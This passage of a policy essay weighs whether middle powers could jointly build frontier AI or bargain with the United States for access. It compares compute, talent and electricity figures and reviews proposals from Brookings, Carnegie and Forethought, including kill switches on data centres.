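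The conclusion is sensitive to the price of a leading cluster. The €20 billion would buy roughly one in 2028, but the blueprint's notes cite a forecast of hundreds of billions for such a cluster. Much of the capacity does not exist yet. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that nobody had started building them, more than a year after the announcement. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters, about 7 percent of the American figure.

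The coalition looks stronger on talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people such as French researchers at American companies, who would be available to the coalition only if they were willing to move. The coalition would also depend on American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges, so the United States could block it. The blueprint makes a fair case that such a coalition could train a good model, but a weaker case that it could do so if the United States objected.

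Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match American spending on AI. It advises them to concentrate on regulated and critical uses, where security and legal control matter more than cost. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Reed in June 2026 that a joint project was promising but probably would not happen.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, also at Carnegie, favour a coalition of democracies led by the United States. They think that other groupings would either lack the scale to compete with China or tie democracies to unreliable partners. The United States already has a majority of compute, so the case for including allies depends on the resources needed to build more, such as electricity. China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023, while the United States generated 4,300 and India 1,900. The United States and India together generated about a third less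 than China, so they would need Europe, Japan and others to overtake it. The allies also supply chipmaking equipment, capital, and places to build if American voters turn against data centres.

The same paper suggests that hosting even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a bloc leverage like OPEC's, if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. This seems too optimistic. If the world's compute keeps growing 3.3-fold per year, losing 5 percent sets it back by about 16 days. Customers of those data centres would suffer, and prices might jump, but a leading state could wait for new capacity to make up the loss.

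Forethought proposed a different plan in its newsletter in 2026. It argued that middle powers should bargain with the United States, which needs their help to beat China, rather than build frontier models themselves. They should supply chips and equipment, invest in American AI companies and host those companies' data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. If the United States refused, they would threaten to supply China instead. Much later, they might demand kill switches on American data centres, so that a government that broke the bargain would lose its compute.

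Forethought measures power by leverage, and the coalition it considers viable joins the middle powers with either the United States or China, whichever offers better terms. This works if the two large states are close enough in power for a third party to decide the outcome. They are not that close in installed compute, since China and all the middle powers together have only 25 percent of it. The plan therefore needs control of chip production to matter more than existing chips, and Forethought warns that the leverage will shrink as the American lead grows. Kill switches are meant to solve this by replacing a veto over chip supply with the ability to do damage.

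Adoption is a less confrontational option. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country can do this without a coalition, but only while someone sells it the models. Forethought expects wide adoption to protect the buyer, because an AI company would lose more by cutting off a large customer. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to make the buyer easier to coerce. Both effects are real, and which one is stronger probably depends on whether the company or its government decides to cut off access, since the company loses the revenue.
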